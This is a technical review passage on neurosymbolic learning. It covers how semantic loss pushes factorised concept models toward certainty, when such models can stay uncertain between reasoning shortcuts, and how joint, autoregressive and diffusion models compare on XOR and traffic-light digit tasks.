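For example, suppose a model gives "only red on" a probability of 0.40, "only green on" 0.20, "neither on" 0.10 and the forbidden "both on" 0.30. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the permitted vectors have probabilities of about 0.47, 0.21 and 0.10. The model is closer to satisfying the rule, but nearly all the probability added to the permitted vectors went to "only red on". It is now 2.18 times as probable as "only green on", up from 2, with no evidence that red is more likely.

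The effect fades as the model learns to satisfy the constraint, because the factor (1 − P)/P approaches zero. In this example, the ratio grows by 9 per cent in the first step. If the permitted vectors kept the same proportions but had a total probability of 0.99, it would grow by only 0.3 per cent. The ratio still grows without limit, so the probability of the most probable output approaches 1, but very slowly. Late in training, the ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so reducing the other outputs to a tenth of their probability takes about a hundred times as many steps, and a real training run usually ends long before that.

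The theorem covers only a single linear layer and a single example. For deeper networks, the evidence is experimental. Zombori and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network with ten hidden layers, and the traffic-light experiment, which used a convolutional network, is consistent with it. An untrained network probably gives similar outputs for all images, which would explain why training favored the same permitted vector for every input.

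Multiple examples can correct one another, but not always. Zombori and colleagues trained a model on one input with two sets of acceptable outputs, {A, B} and {A, C}. Only A fits both, but the model initially favoured B and C. With three possible outputs, training always found A. With ten, it missed A in six of 30 trials, and with 100 it missed A in all ten trials. The winner-take-all effect can therefore prevent a model from learning an answer that the data determine.

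### A violation has only one explanation

In July 2025, van Krieken and colleagues replied that the traffic-light experiment contains no reasoning shortcut for the factorised model. The only concept vector that breaks the rule is "both on", so a label of 0 means that both images show a 1. Once the network recognises a 1, it can also learn the 0s, because any permitted pair that contains a 1 must also contain a 0. The experiment therefore cannot show how a factorised model behaves when several groundings fit the data.

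Violations do not have this effect in every task. In XOR, a pair of equal digits violates the constraint "the digits differ", so the training data already contain many violations. But each has two explanations, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a factorised model can still swap 0 and 1.

The driving example is even closer, because it uses the same logic as the traffic light. The traffic-light rule holds if red is off or green is off, and the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. In both tasks, one label has three explanations and the other has one. The label "go" means that a frame contains neither a pedestrian nor a red light. The network can still classify pedestrians as red lights, because it sees the whole street in one image, whereas each light in the digit experiment has its own image.

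The counting method from 2023 shows how much this matters. The table uses it to count the admissible groundings for the traffic light made of digits.

| What the network reads | With violations in the training data | Without violations |
|---|---|---|
| One light at a time, with a separate network for each | 1 | 8 |
| One light at a time, with the same network for both | 1 | 2 |
| Both lights together | 27 | 27 |

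A network that reads both lights together can map each of the three permitted combinations to any of the three permitted vectors, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groundings. None of these violates the constraint. The number is the same for joint and factorised models, because a factorised model can represent every deterministic grounding.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires compared a factorised model that processes one light at a time with a joint model that processes both together. The factorised model had one admissible grounding and the joint model had 27, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of independence, which would require both models to process the images in the same way. In their reply, van Krieken and colleagues trained a joint model that processes the digits one after the other, and it also learned to recognise them.

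The count also limits what the winner-take-all effect can explain. The loss treats the joint model's three permitted outputs identically, so even without a winner, nothing in training would lead the model to match each output to the right combination, such as "only red on". Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires come close to this explanation when they compare the failure to a reasoning shortcut and note that the constraint does not distinguish between the permitted cases.

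The two sides also mean different things by "bias". Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires call a model deterministically biased if training drives its probabilities to 0 or 1. Their successful factorised model is also biased by this definition, because it becomes almost certain about every digit. Van Krieken and colleagues object to certainty without evidence, and in this experiment the violations provide that evidence.

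### Dependent models can be biased too

Karlsson Faronius, Zuidberg dos Martires and De Raedt made an earlier version of the objection in *Independence is not the issue*, a poster for a 2025 winter conference. They attributed the bias to determinism, meaning that the concepts determine with certainty whether the rule holds. They tested a model in which green depends on red. It predicts the probability that red is on, the probability that green is on if red is on, and the probability that green is on if red is off. They found a deterministic bias in this model as well. When they made the condition false in 60 per cent of cases, a factorised model showed no bias.

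The loss explains the result for the dependent model. Write p(g | r) for the probability that green is on if red is on. With only permitted examples, the loss is

−log(1 − p(r) p(g | r)),

which is the factorised loss with p(g | r) in place of p(g). If both probabilities start at 1/2, training lowers them together, and the model becomes almost certain that red is off. The probability of green when red is off does not appear in the loss, so training never changes it.

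However, the dependent model has solutions that no factorised model can represent. If p(r) is 1/2, p(g | r) is 0 and green has a probability of 1/2 when red is off, the model always satisfies the rule. It gives "only red on" a probability of 1/2, and "only green on" and "both off" 1/4 each. The poster therefore supports the conclusion, which van Krieken and colleagues had also reached in 2024, that a model able to express uncertainty may still lose it in training, but it does not show that a factorised model could have kept that uncertainty.

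### Factorised models also settle on one explanation

Independence does not prevent a model from favouring one of several equally good answers. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, studied how this happens in factorised models. In abductive learning, a logical reasoner revises the network's predictions to fit the rules, and the revised predictions become the targets for the next round of training. In the version Gao and Jiang analysed, each update follows the gradient of the semantic loss, up to a rescaling that depends on how the examples share weights. Their theory covers yes-or-no concepts and a model that learns only its last layer.

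They define an explanation as a complete assignment of concept values to the training data that satisfies all the constraints. They prove that an explanation attracts nearby training states exactly when every other explanation differs from it in at least two values. For a single XOR pair with the label 1, the explanations (0, 1) and (1, 0) differ in both digits, so each attracts nearby states, whether or not it is correct. For the traffic light, "only red on" and "neither on" differ only in the red light. A model can move between them without incurring any loss, so neither attracts all the states around it.

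If all explanations differ from each other in at least two values, then once the model satisfies all the constraints together with a probability above 1/2, further training with small enough steps keeps the explanation that is currently most probable. In the XOR example, this means a loss below ln 2, which is also the lowest loss barrier between the two solutions.

The explanation a model learns can depend on the optimiser as well as the starting point. In Gao and Jiang's experiments, ordinary neural networks learned different explanations from the same supervision when trained with SGD than when trained with Adam, both standard optimisers.

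Gao and Jiang also prove that training can fail even when only the correct explanation satisfies all the constraints. If the examples share one predictor, the model can settle in a state that breaks some constraints and gets some concepts wrong. They observed this from random starting points. The absence of shortcuts therefore helps explain why the factorised model could learn the digits, but does not guarantee success in other tasks.

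### Constraints alongside annotated data

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also argue that the 2024 analysis does not apply to semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few annotated examples and many unannotated ones. Here the semantic loss is added to an ordinary supervised loss. Xu and colleagues used it this way on MNIST with 100 annotated images. Adding the constraint that each image belongs to exactly one class raised test accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent.

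In this setting, the push towards certainty is useful. Each image shows one digit, and the annotated examples establish which output stands for which digit. But an unannotated image contributes only to the semantic loss. If it could equally be a 4 or a 9, a factorised model can reach zero loss only by putting all the probability on one of them. The annotations make that digit more likely to be right, but the theorem still applies to the image.

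### Programs that can express any distribution

Finally, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires argue that factorisation does not limit what a system can express. DeepProbLog extends a Turing-complete probabilistic language, one that can express any computation. They argue that such a language can represent any probability distribution with rules and independent random choices.

This is true if the programmer may add random facts. For the traffic light, a program could use one fact for "a light is on", with probability 2/3, and another for "the light that is on is red", with probability 1/2. Red is on if both facts are true, and green is on if only the first is. The lights then depend on each other even though the two facts are independent. Each permitted vector has a probability of 1/3, and the lights are never on together.

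Van Krieken and colleagues regard this program as going beyond the independence assumption, because its network no longer predicts the two lights separately. They add that the fixed benchmark programs, which lack such extra facts, still cannot represent many distributions, however powerful the neural network is. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires concede that in languages with a finite vocabulary, independent choices cannot represent every distribution unless complex numbers are allowed as weights.

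Extra facts can also bring back the large number of probabilities that independence was meant to avoid. The poster's dependent model needs three probabilities, one for red and two for green. If each further concept can depend arbitrarily on all the previous ones, it needs twice as many probabilities as the one before, and the total is as large as for a complete table of the concept vectors. A programmer can use fewer facts by assuming a simpler kind of dependence, such as a mixture with a few components.

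Marra and colleagues, in a paper that grew out of a workshop in October 2026, accept the main point of each side. They consider independence a modelling choice because DeepProbLog's rules can also make concepts dependent through shared causes or conditional predictions. Predicting each concept separately therefore limits a particular model but not the expressive power of the language. They add that the results on uncertainty and shortcuts remain relevant whenever a model imposes this factorisation. They also list systems that connect the concepts directly, such as neural versions of Markov logic, which defines a joint distribution by attaching weights to logical rules.

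## The proof that factorised models cannot stay uncertain between shortcuts (July 2025)

The traffic light made of digits could not show how a factorised model handles shortcuts, because the model that read one light at a time had only one admissible grounding. In July 2025, van Krieken and colleagues studied tasks with several admissible groundings. They proved that, except in special cases, a factorised model cannot divide its probability among different groundings and still predict every label correctly. They also compared factorised and joint models on tasks with and without a shortcut.

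Like the 2023 count, the proof assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label, so the result doesn't depend on hidden lamps or noisy labels.

### Confusion sets and two degrees of awareness

Choose a set A of admissible groundings, such as the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1. The confusion set of a true concept vector g contains every vector to which some grounding in A sends g:

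V(g) = { α(g) : α in A }.

In the XOR task, the correct grounding sends (0, 1) to itself and the swap sends it to (1, 0), so the confusion set of (0, 1) is {(0, 1), (1, 0)}. All vectors in a confusion set yield the same label, because every grounding in A is admissible.

A mixture gives each grounding in A a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For an image of g, it assigns each vector the total weight of the groundings that map g to that vector. Every such mixture predicts the labels perfectly, as the weighted-average result of 2023 implies.

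Van Krieken and colleagues define two degrees of shortcut awareness for a class of models:

- The class is weakly aware over A if it can represent at least one mixture in which every grounding in A has a positive weight.
- The class is completely aware over A if it can represent every mixture.

Even a mixture with weights of 0.999 and 0.001 satisfies weak awareness, although a user would hardly notice the uncertainty. Both definitions cover only what a model can represent, not what it learns.

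The theorems cover every factorised model, meaning any function from images to n concept probabilities, so a bigger network or more data cannot avoid the result.

### When a factorised model can represent some mixture

The theorem on weak awareness is:

If factorised models are weakly aware over A, then the confusion set of every true vector is the cover of an implicant of its label's constraint.

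The proof starts with a factorised model that represents a mixture whose weights are all positive. For an image of g, this model gives positive probability to exactly the vectors in V(g). All of them yield the right label, so the model satisfies the constraint with probability 1. By the 2024 theorem, the model's fixed concepts then form an implicant whose cover is exactly the set of vectors with positive probability, so V(g) equals that cover.

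A cover with k open concepts contains 2ᵏ vectors, so a factorised model cannot be weakly aware if the size of any confusion set is not a power of two, such as three, five or six.

Passing the test is not enough, because the same weights must produce a factorised distribution for every true vector. Suppose two binary concepts have no effect on the label, and A contains five groundings. The first four send every true vector to (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) respectively. The fifth sends one true vector to (1, 1) and another to (1, 0). The confusion sets of these two true vectors both contain all four vectors, so both are covers. Two binary concepts are independent only if p(0, 0)p(1, 1) = p(0, 1)p(1, 0). If the first four groundings have weights w₁ to w₄, independence requires w₁w₄ < w₂w₃ for the first of these true vectors and w₁w₄ > w₂w₃ for the second, so no positive weights work for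 both.

### When a factorised model can represent every mixture

Complete awareness has an exact condition:

Factorised models are completely aware over A if and only if every confusion set consists of either one vector or two vectors that differ in one concept.

A completely aware class is also weakly aware, so each confusion set must be a cover. Suppose we pick one grounding for each vector in V(g) and give the other groundings weight 0. Varying the remaining weights produces every distribution over V(g), and a factorised model has to represent them all. If the cover leaves two concepts open, one of these distributions splits the probability evenly between the vector with both concepts on and the vector with both off. A factorised model cannot represent this distribution because it is not a product. The same problem arises with more open concepts, so at most one concept can be open.

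For the converse, if V(g) is a single vector, the model represents it by fixing every concept. If V(g) is a pair of vectors that differ in one concept, the model fixes the other concepts and gives the differing concept a probability equal to the total weight of the groundings that turn it on. It can do this separately for each image, so the same model represents the mixture on all of them.

### XOR and a concept that the label ignores

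In XOR, suppose the correct grounding and the swap each have weight 1/2. A factorised model can match this mixture only digit by digit, by giving each value probability 1/2. It then assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four concept vectors, so it predicts each label with probability 1/2.

Even a little uncertainty also lowers the probability of the right label. With weights of 0.9 on (0, 1) and 0.1 on (1, 0), the first digit is a 1 with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9. Multiplying the digit probabilities gives (0, 1) a probability of 0.81 and (1, 0) a probability of 0.01, so the right label has a probability of 0.82.

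The theorem leads to the same conclusion without numbers. In XOR, only an assignment of both digits guarantees the label, so every implicant covers a single vector, while every confusion set contains two vectors.

Van Krieken and colleagues also describe a task that factorised models can handle. The label equals the first of two concepts, and the second has no effect on it. The set A contains the correct grounding and one that flips the second concept. The confusion set of (1, 0) is then {(1, 0), (1, 1)}, which is the cover of "first concept on". If the correct grounding has weight w, the model fixes the first concept and gives the true value of the second a probability of w. (The formula they print gives the second concept the same probability of being on whatever its true value is, which is right only when w is 1/2.)

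They consider such programs meaningless in practice, since the labels fully supervise one concept and ignore the other. But whether the condition holds depends on the groundings in A as well as on the program. In the example of the car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, A could contain the correct grounding and one that adds a red light to every scene with only a pedestrian. The confusion set of "only a pedestrian" then contains "only a pedestrian" and "both", which differ in one concept, and every other confusion set contains a single vector. A factorised model is completely aware over A, so it can be certain of the pedestrian and unsure about the light.

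The result is much more restrictive if A contains every admissible grounding of a network that reads the whole image. Such a grounding can map g to any vector with the same label, so the confusion set contains all the vectors with that label. A factorised model is then weakly aware exactly when each label fixes the values of certain concepts and leaves the rest free. These are also the constraints for which the semantic loss is convex. The cover condition is sufficient in this case because weighting all the groundings equally gives a uniform distribution over the cover, and that distribution factorises.

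### Twenty runs on XOR

Van Krieken and colleagues tested a factorised model on XOR, where the theorem rules out staying uncertain between shortcuts. They applied the same copy of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to both images and trained it for five epochs. All 20 runs learned the label, but 11 of them learned the digits swapped.

The average concept accuracy was 45.01 per cent, with a standard deviation of 50.96 points. These figures fit nine runs that got almost every digit right and 11 that got almost every digit wrong, so no run was near the average. The average calibration error was 54.96 on a scale from 0 to 100, because the 11 swapped runs were almost completely confident in their wrong answers.

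### A loss with an even target

A joint model can represent an even split, but the winner-take-all effect works against it when training minimises the semantic loss. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore used a loss that measures the distance to an even split directly. It comes from *Semantic Objective Functions* (2024), which turns a logical formula into a probability distribution and adds the model's divergence from that distribution to the ordinary training loss. If m concept vectors are consistent with the label, the loss is

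−(1/m) Σ log(m p(c | x)), summed over those m vectors.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution over the consistent vectors to the model's distribution. It is zero only if each of these vectors has probability 1/m. It equals the semantic loss plus the divergence from the same uniform distribution to the model's distribution conditioned on the constraint. The semantic loss penalises probability on inconsistent vectors, and the second term penalises an uneven split among the consistent ones.

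With a softmax output, a gradient descent step on the uniform-target loss with learning rate λ changes a consistent vector's score by λ(1/m − p), where p is the vector's current probability. The score rises if p is below 1/m and falls if p is above it. In the earlier traffic-light example, one step on the semantic loss raised the ratio of "only red on" to "only green on" from 2 to 2.18. The same step on the uniform-target loss lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.64.

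For a factorised model, the new loss fails completely on XOR. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities that the digits are 1. When the label is 1, the loss contains the logarithms of p₁(1 − p₂) and (1 − p₁)p₂. When the label is 0, it contains those of p₁p₂ and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). In both cases the sum is

−log 2 − ½ [log p₁ + log(1 − p₁) + log p₂ + log(1 − p₂)],

so the label has no effect on the loss at all. The minimum is at p₁ = p₂ = 1/2 for every pair of images, and a model trained this way learns nothing about the digits.

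### Three models, two losses and two tasks

Van Krieken and colleagues compared three models on XOR and on the traffic light made of digits, with violations included. The factorised model applies one network to each digit. The softmax model reads both images together and has one output for each of the four concept vectors. The autoregressive model predicts the left digit, then the right digit given the value chosen for the left, so it can represent dependence between the two digits. The table shows averages over 20 runs on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower calibration errors are better.

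| Model and loss | Traffic light: label accuracy | Traffic light: concept accuracy | Traffic light: calibration error | XOR: label accuracy | XOR: concept accuracy | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, semantic loss | 99.91 | 99.87 | 0.22 | 99.83 | 45.01 | 54.96 |
| Factorised, uniform target | 70.58 | 46.32 | 30.17 | 51.47 | 46.31 | 28.69 |
| Softmax, semantic loss | 99.86 | 69.32 | 29.74 | 99.73 | 53.55 | 45.03 |
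| Softmax, uniform target | 99.86 | 75.73 | 0.77 | 99.73 | 45.61 | 6.62 |
| Autoregressive, semantic loss | 99.91 | 99.91 | 0.09 | 99.86 | 45.00 | 54.97 |
| Autoregressive, uniform target | 99.83 | 88.83 | 14.98 | 99.88 | 50.99 | 10.24 |

Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed autoregressive model can solve the traffic-light task and also stay uncertain between the correct concepts and the shortcut in XOR, but no single row of the table fully supports both claims. With the semantic loss, the autoregressive model got 99.91 per cent of the traffic-light concepts right, but its calibration error on XOR was 54.97, the same as the factorised model's. Its average accuracy and standard deviation on XOR also match the factorised model's almost exactly, so it probably learned the swap in 11 runs too. With the uniform target, its calibration error on XOR fell to 10.24, but on the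 traffic-light task its concept accuracy dropped by 11 points and its calibration error rose from 0.09 to 14.98. A developer would therefore have to know whether a task has shortcuts before choosing the loss.

The softmax model with the uniform target has the lowest calibration error on XOR, at 6.62, and an error of only 0.77 on the traffic light. The target gives each of the three permitted vectors probability 1/3, so each light in a permitted pair is on with probability 1/3, and the most probable value is always "off". A model that reads every permitted pair as two 0s and recognises violations would get about 75 per cent of the traffic light digits right, which matches the softmax model's concept accuracy of 75.73 per cent. The softmax model is well calibrated there only because about 35 per cent of the digits in permitted pairs happen to be 1s, close to the 1/3 that it predicts. If nine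 out of ten images showed a 0, the share of 1s in permitted pairs would be 9 per cent, and the same model would have a calibration error of about 24.

On XOR, concept accuracy is not a useful measure of awareness, because a model that splits its probability evenly gets about half the digits right, with the exact share depending on how it breaks near-ties. Van Krieken and colleagues also warn that XOR runs divide so sharply into good and bad that large differences in the averages are sometimes not statistically significant.

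The label accuracies in the row for the factorised model with the uniform target confirm the theory. The 51.47 per cent on XOR is close to chance, and the 70.58 per cent on the traffic light is about what a model would score by always answering that the rule holds. The traffic-light result can be calculated from the loss. The factorised model that minimises it gives an image of a 1 a probability of about 0.69 of being on and an image of a 0 a probability of 1/3. Two 1s are then both on with probability 0.48, which is just too low for the model to report a violation.

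The concept results in the same row are harder to explain. The traffic-light model just described would classify the digits correctly at a threshold of 1/2, but the reported accuracy is 46 per cent, which is what a model would score by reading every image as a 0. On XOR, a model that gives every digit a probability of 1/2 should have a calibration error of at most about 4 on these images, but the reported error is 28.69.

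Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, repeated the test on a version of XOR that uses the parity of each digit. The factorised model collapsed as predicted, with a probability of almost exactly 1/2 for every parity and a label accuracy of 50.1 per cent. But its calibration error was only 1.6 on the same scale of 100, so calibration error is informative only alongside label accuracy.

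The architecture also had a large effect. In the autoregressive model, the part that predicts the right digit receives only one number computed from the left image. When van Krieken and colleagues gave it the full representation of both images, it became overconfident in one permitted vector on the traffic light, like the softmax model. They did not tune any settings, so the table shows what these particular designs learned in five epochs, not the best each kind of model can do.

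### Whether an even split is the right target

For XOR, there is a strong case for splitting the weight evenly between the two groundings, because this gives the lowest worst-case concept loss. A model that gives the correct grounding a weight of q has a concept loss of −ln q on each pair. If it puts all its weight on one grounding, its loss is either zero or infinite, and the labels are not enough to tell which. With an even split, the loss is 0.69 whichever grounding is correct.

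Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf argue from symmetry. If a relabelling of the concepts leaves every program output unchanged, the rules and labels provide no reason to prefer one version to the other. A distribution over the interchangeable vectors that is unchanged by every such relabelling must therefore give them all equal probability. They use this to correct a trained model without retraining it. For XOR, they average the model's probability for each concept vector with its probability for the vector with both values flipped. A model that was certain of (0, 1) then gives 1/2 each to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its label predictions do not change. The averaged model is a mixture of two factorised models, so it does not contradict the theorem. On the parity task, averaging reduced the calibration error from 53.9 to 1.3 at a label accuracy of 97.0 per cent.

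Van Krieken and colleagues define awareness as spreading probability over a confusion set, which takes into account all the training data and the network's design, but the loss they used spreads it over every vector consistent with a single example's label. In XOR the two sets are the same. On the traffic light, a network that reads one light at a time has only one admissible grounding, so every confusion set is a single vector, but the loss's target is still an even split over three. A model with a probability of 0.98 on the correct vector and 0.01 on each of the other two permitted vectors has a semantic loss of zero and a uniform-target loss of about 2. Training then penalises the model for recognising the digits, which explains why the autoregressive model did worse with this loss.

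MNIST-Half shows how the sets can differ when a task does have shortcuts. With a shared classifier, its training sums allow three ways of reading the digits 2, 3 and 4, so the pair (2, 3) can be read as (2, 3), (3, 2) or (4, 1). The pair (1, 4) also sums to 5, so the loss would give it a probability of 1/4, although no admissible grounding maps (2, 3) to (1, 4).

Researchers disagree on which of these sets should be uncertain. In 2024, Marconato and colleagues required a model to be confident about every concept that shortcuts do not affect. The uniform-target loss violates this requirement on the traffic light. Marconato and colleagues' later overview describes awareness as a mixture of the shortcuts that remain after developers have tried all feasible remedies, in which each has a positive but not necessarily equal weight. *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) applies shortcut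 awareness to ontologies, the large formal vocabularies used in fields such as biology, and defines it as giving substantial probability to every assignment consistent with the constraints. Under that definition, a model that correctly identifies both lights in a permitted pair would not be aware.

Symmetry is also a limited guide because some shortcuts are not reversible. In MNIST-Half, the correct grounding is the only one-to-one grounding that fits the sums. Considering only reversible relabellings of the digits therefore leaves no alternatives to average over, and a model that has learned a shortcut merging two digits stays confident.

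Choosing too many relabellings can lower label accuracy. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested this on a task that groups the digits from 0 to 5 into three classes: 0 alone, 1 and 2, and 3 to 5. When they wrongly treated 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2, label accuracy fell from 99.6 to 83.5 per cent, while the calibration error on the ambiguous digits stayed below 1. A drop in label accuracy on held-out data can therefore reveal a mistaken symmetry that the calibration error does not.

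An even split is also wrong when evidence outside the rules favours one reading. Suppose a developer knows that 70 per cent of the digits in an XOR dataset are 1s. A network that reads 70 per cent of the images as 0s has then almost certainly learned the swap, so the two readings should not get equal probability. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge that their method cannot represent the correct distribution when weak evidence makes it close to even but not exactly even.

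*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) builds such knowledge into training. It keeps the concept network factorised and adds a prior distribution over the hidden concepts, derived from general statements about how they relate. A prior can make one grounding more likely than another, but the factorised network still cannot represent uncertainty between two groundings that are equally likely under the prior.

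Removing the uncertainty is sometimes easier than representing it. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit as an anchor and favours the assignment whose images resemble the anchors. In XOR with a shared classifier, one labelled image of a 1 would be enough to rule out the swap if the network classifies other images of a 1 the same way.

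## Autoregressive and diffusion models of concepts (2023 to 2026)

The joint models in the XOR comparison had only four possible concept vectors, so their loss could be computed by listing all four and adding up the probabilities of those that gave the right label. Twenty binary concepts have more than a million possible vectors. A factorised model can still compute the loss over that many when the constraint has a compact circuit, but the circuit's multiplications are correct only if the concepts are independent.

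Researchers have tried two ways to avoid this problem. During training, a 2023 method replaces the joint model with a factorised approximation near a sample drawn from that model. A 2025 method builds the joint model from a series of factorised steps.

### Why the sum is hard for a joint model

An autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another, each given the values chosen so far:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | c₁, x) × … × p(cₙ | c₁, …, cₙ₋₁, x).

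An autoregressive model can represent any joint distribution over concepts. The probability of one complete concept vector is easy to compute, but summing the probabilities of many vectors is difficult.

Suppose a rule requires exactly three of twenty lamps to be on. With a factorised model, an algorithm can compute the rule's probability by going through the lamps in order and storing only the probabilities that zero, one, two or three are on so far. After two lamps, "on, off" and "off, on" both count as one lamp on, so the algorithm can treat them alike. In an autoregressive model, these two histories can lead to different probabilities for the third lamp, so the algorithm must track them separately, and the number of histories can double with every lamp.

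Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, point out that even the probability of a single concept is #P-hard to compute for an autoregressive model. With twenty lamps, a factorised model outputs the probability that the twentieth is on, whereas an autoregressive model outputs that probability only conditional on the states of the other nineteen. A direct calculation therefore has to sum over all 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations of those states.

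Semantic probabilistic layers avoid the problem by allowing only joint distributions whose circuits are compatible with the constraint's circuit. This works only if the constraint compiles into a circuit of manageable size.

### The pseudo-semantic loss

Ahmed and colleagues keep the autoregressive model and approximate the sum. Their method draws one complete vector from the model. For each position, it then tries every possible value while keeping the others fixed, and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. The product of these distributions is a factorised distribution centred on the sample, which an ordinary constraint circuit can process. The method averages the constraint's probability under this local distribution over samples, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that average. For a Sudoku grid with 81 cells and nine digits, the model must evaluate 81 × 9 = 729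 sequences per sample.

The approximation can preserve uncertainty that a factorised model cannot represent. Suppose a joint model gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) probability 1/2 each in the XOR task. If the sample is (0, 1), the second digit must be 1 given that the first is 0, and the first must be 0 given that the second is 1. The local distribution therefore assigns probability 1 to (0, 1), and the loss is zero.

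For other constraints, part of the old penalty remains. Suppose a model gives "only red on", "only green on" and "neither on" probability 1/3 each, so it never breaks the traffic-light rule. Around the sample "neither on", each light is on with probability 1/2, given that the other is off. Multiplying these probabilities gives "both on" a probability of 1/4. Averaged over the three samples, the rule holds with probability 11/12, so the loss is about 0.09 rather than 0.

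Ahmed and colleagues tested the loss on finding minimum-weight routes across 12-by-12 Warcraft maps and on solving Sudoku puzzles with ten missing entries. The table gives percentages of test cases.

| Model | Warcraft: cheapest route | Warcraft: valid route | Sudoku: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | 55.0 | 56.9 | 16.8 |
| Independent outputs with semantic loss | 59.4 | 61.2 | 22.1 |
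| Autoregressive outputs | 62.0 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Autoregressive outputs with pseudo-semantic loss | 66.0 | 79.0 | 28.2 |

On the maps, switching to an autoregressive network without a constraint loss produced most of the gain in valid routes, and the new loss added only 2.4 points. On Sudoku, the new loss added 5.8 points, while the autoregressive network alone did only slightly better than independent outputs with the semantic loss. The networks also differ in architecture, so dependence may not explain the whole difference. Semantic probabilistic layers reached 78.2 per cent on the same map task, but they require a compatible circuit.

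The method also works with language models, for which nobody can write down such a circuit. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a constraint that forbids a list of offensive words. They then generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 34.1 per cent for the original model, 14.1 per cent after an existing fine-tuning method and 9.8 per cent when they added the pseudo-semantic loss.

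In all these tasks, the outputs have a fixed meaning. The training data for the maps and puzzles contain the correct routes and solutions, and the words of a text need no interpretation. The experiments therefore show that a constraint can guide a joint model, but they do not test whether the model stays uncertain between groundings.

### Hiding and revealing concepts

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, apply joint modelling to concepts that have no annotations. Their system, NeSyDM, adapts masked diffusion, a technique for generating text and other discrete data.

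A diffusion model learns to undo a process that destroys information. Here, the process replaces concept values with a placeholder called the mask. At each time t from 0 to 1, each concept is masked with probability t, independently of the others, so all the values are visible at time 0 and hidden at time 1.

To generate a concept vector, the model runs the process backwards, starting with every concept hidden. At each step, a network receives the image and the values revealed so far, and predicts a separate distribution for each hidden concept. The sampler draws values from these distributions, reveals some of them and hides the rest again. Revealed values stay fixed in later steps.

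Concepts revealed in the same step are therefore independent given the image and the values revealed earlier, but they can depend on concepts revealed in other steps. If the sampler reveals one concept at a time, the process is an autoregressive model with a random order, which can represent any joint distribution. The process is an ordinary factorised model if the sampler reveals every concept in one step.

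### Following XOR through the steps

Suppose two images show a 0 and a 1, the pair is labelled as having different digits, and the model assigns equal probability to the correct grounding and the one that swaps 0 and 1. When both digits are hidden, the network gives each digit a 1/2 probability of being a 1.

The sampler picks one of the digits at random, say the first, and draws its value. If the value is 0, the model has used the correct grounding. The network then takes the two images and the revealed 0 as input and assigns probability 1 to the second digit being 1. If the first value is 1, the model has used the swap, and the network assigns probability 1 to the second digit being 0. The sampler returns (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) half the time, and the label is always right.

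If the sampler revealed both digits in the first step, it would draw all four vectors equally often and get the label wrong half the time. With T equal time steps, both digits are revealed in the same step with probability 1/T, so the label is wrong with probability 1/(2T). Van Krieken and colleagues avoid this in small tasks by revealing exactly one concept per step. For a map with 900 squares, they used 20 steps, revealing about 45 squares at a time.

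The second step of the XOR example works only if the network sees both images. When the first digit is revealed as 0 and the second image shows a 1, the correct second digit depends on the first image. It must be 1 if the first image shows a 0, which the model has read correctly, and 0 if the first image shows a 1, which the model has swapped.

### The loss and its three parts

A text-generating diffusion model trains on complete sentences, hides some of the words and learns to restore them. NeSyDM has no complete concept vectors to start from, because the training data contain only labels. For each example, it therefore draws a concept vector from its own current predictions, restricted to vectors that produce the observed label. It then chooses a time t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each concept with probability t. Write c for the drawn vector and cₜ for the partly hidden one. The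 loss has three parts:

- The concept unmasking loss is −(1/t) Σ log p(cᵢ | cₜ, x), summed over the hidden concepts. It trains the network to restore the values in c.
- The output unmasking loss is −Σ log p(yⱼ | cₜ, x), summed over the parts of the label, such as the digits of a sum. The probability of each part is a weighted model count, computed from the network's factorised predictions given the revealed values.
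- The entropy term is minus the entropy of the distribution from which the method draws c. It rewards the model for covering many of the vectors that fit the label.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the expected total is an upper bound on −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the label's probability under their diffusion process. They had to extend the usual proof for masked diffusion because it assumes that everything the model reveals in one step is independent. That assumption holds for the concepts but not for the parts of the label, since the same concepts can affect several parts.

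The theorem about implicants still applies to the first step, when every concept is hidden. In the XOR example, both digits are hidden a third of the time if t is uniform. When they are, an evenly split model assigns probability 1/2 to the correct label, so its output unmasking loss is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23. The entropy term exactly cancels its concept unmasking loss of ln 2. With equal weights on the three parts of the loss, the total is about 0.23 for the even split and 0 for a model that is certain of one grounding, so training is still biased toward certainty.

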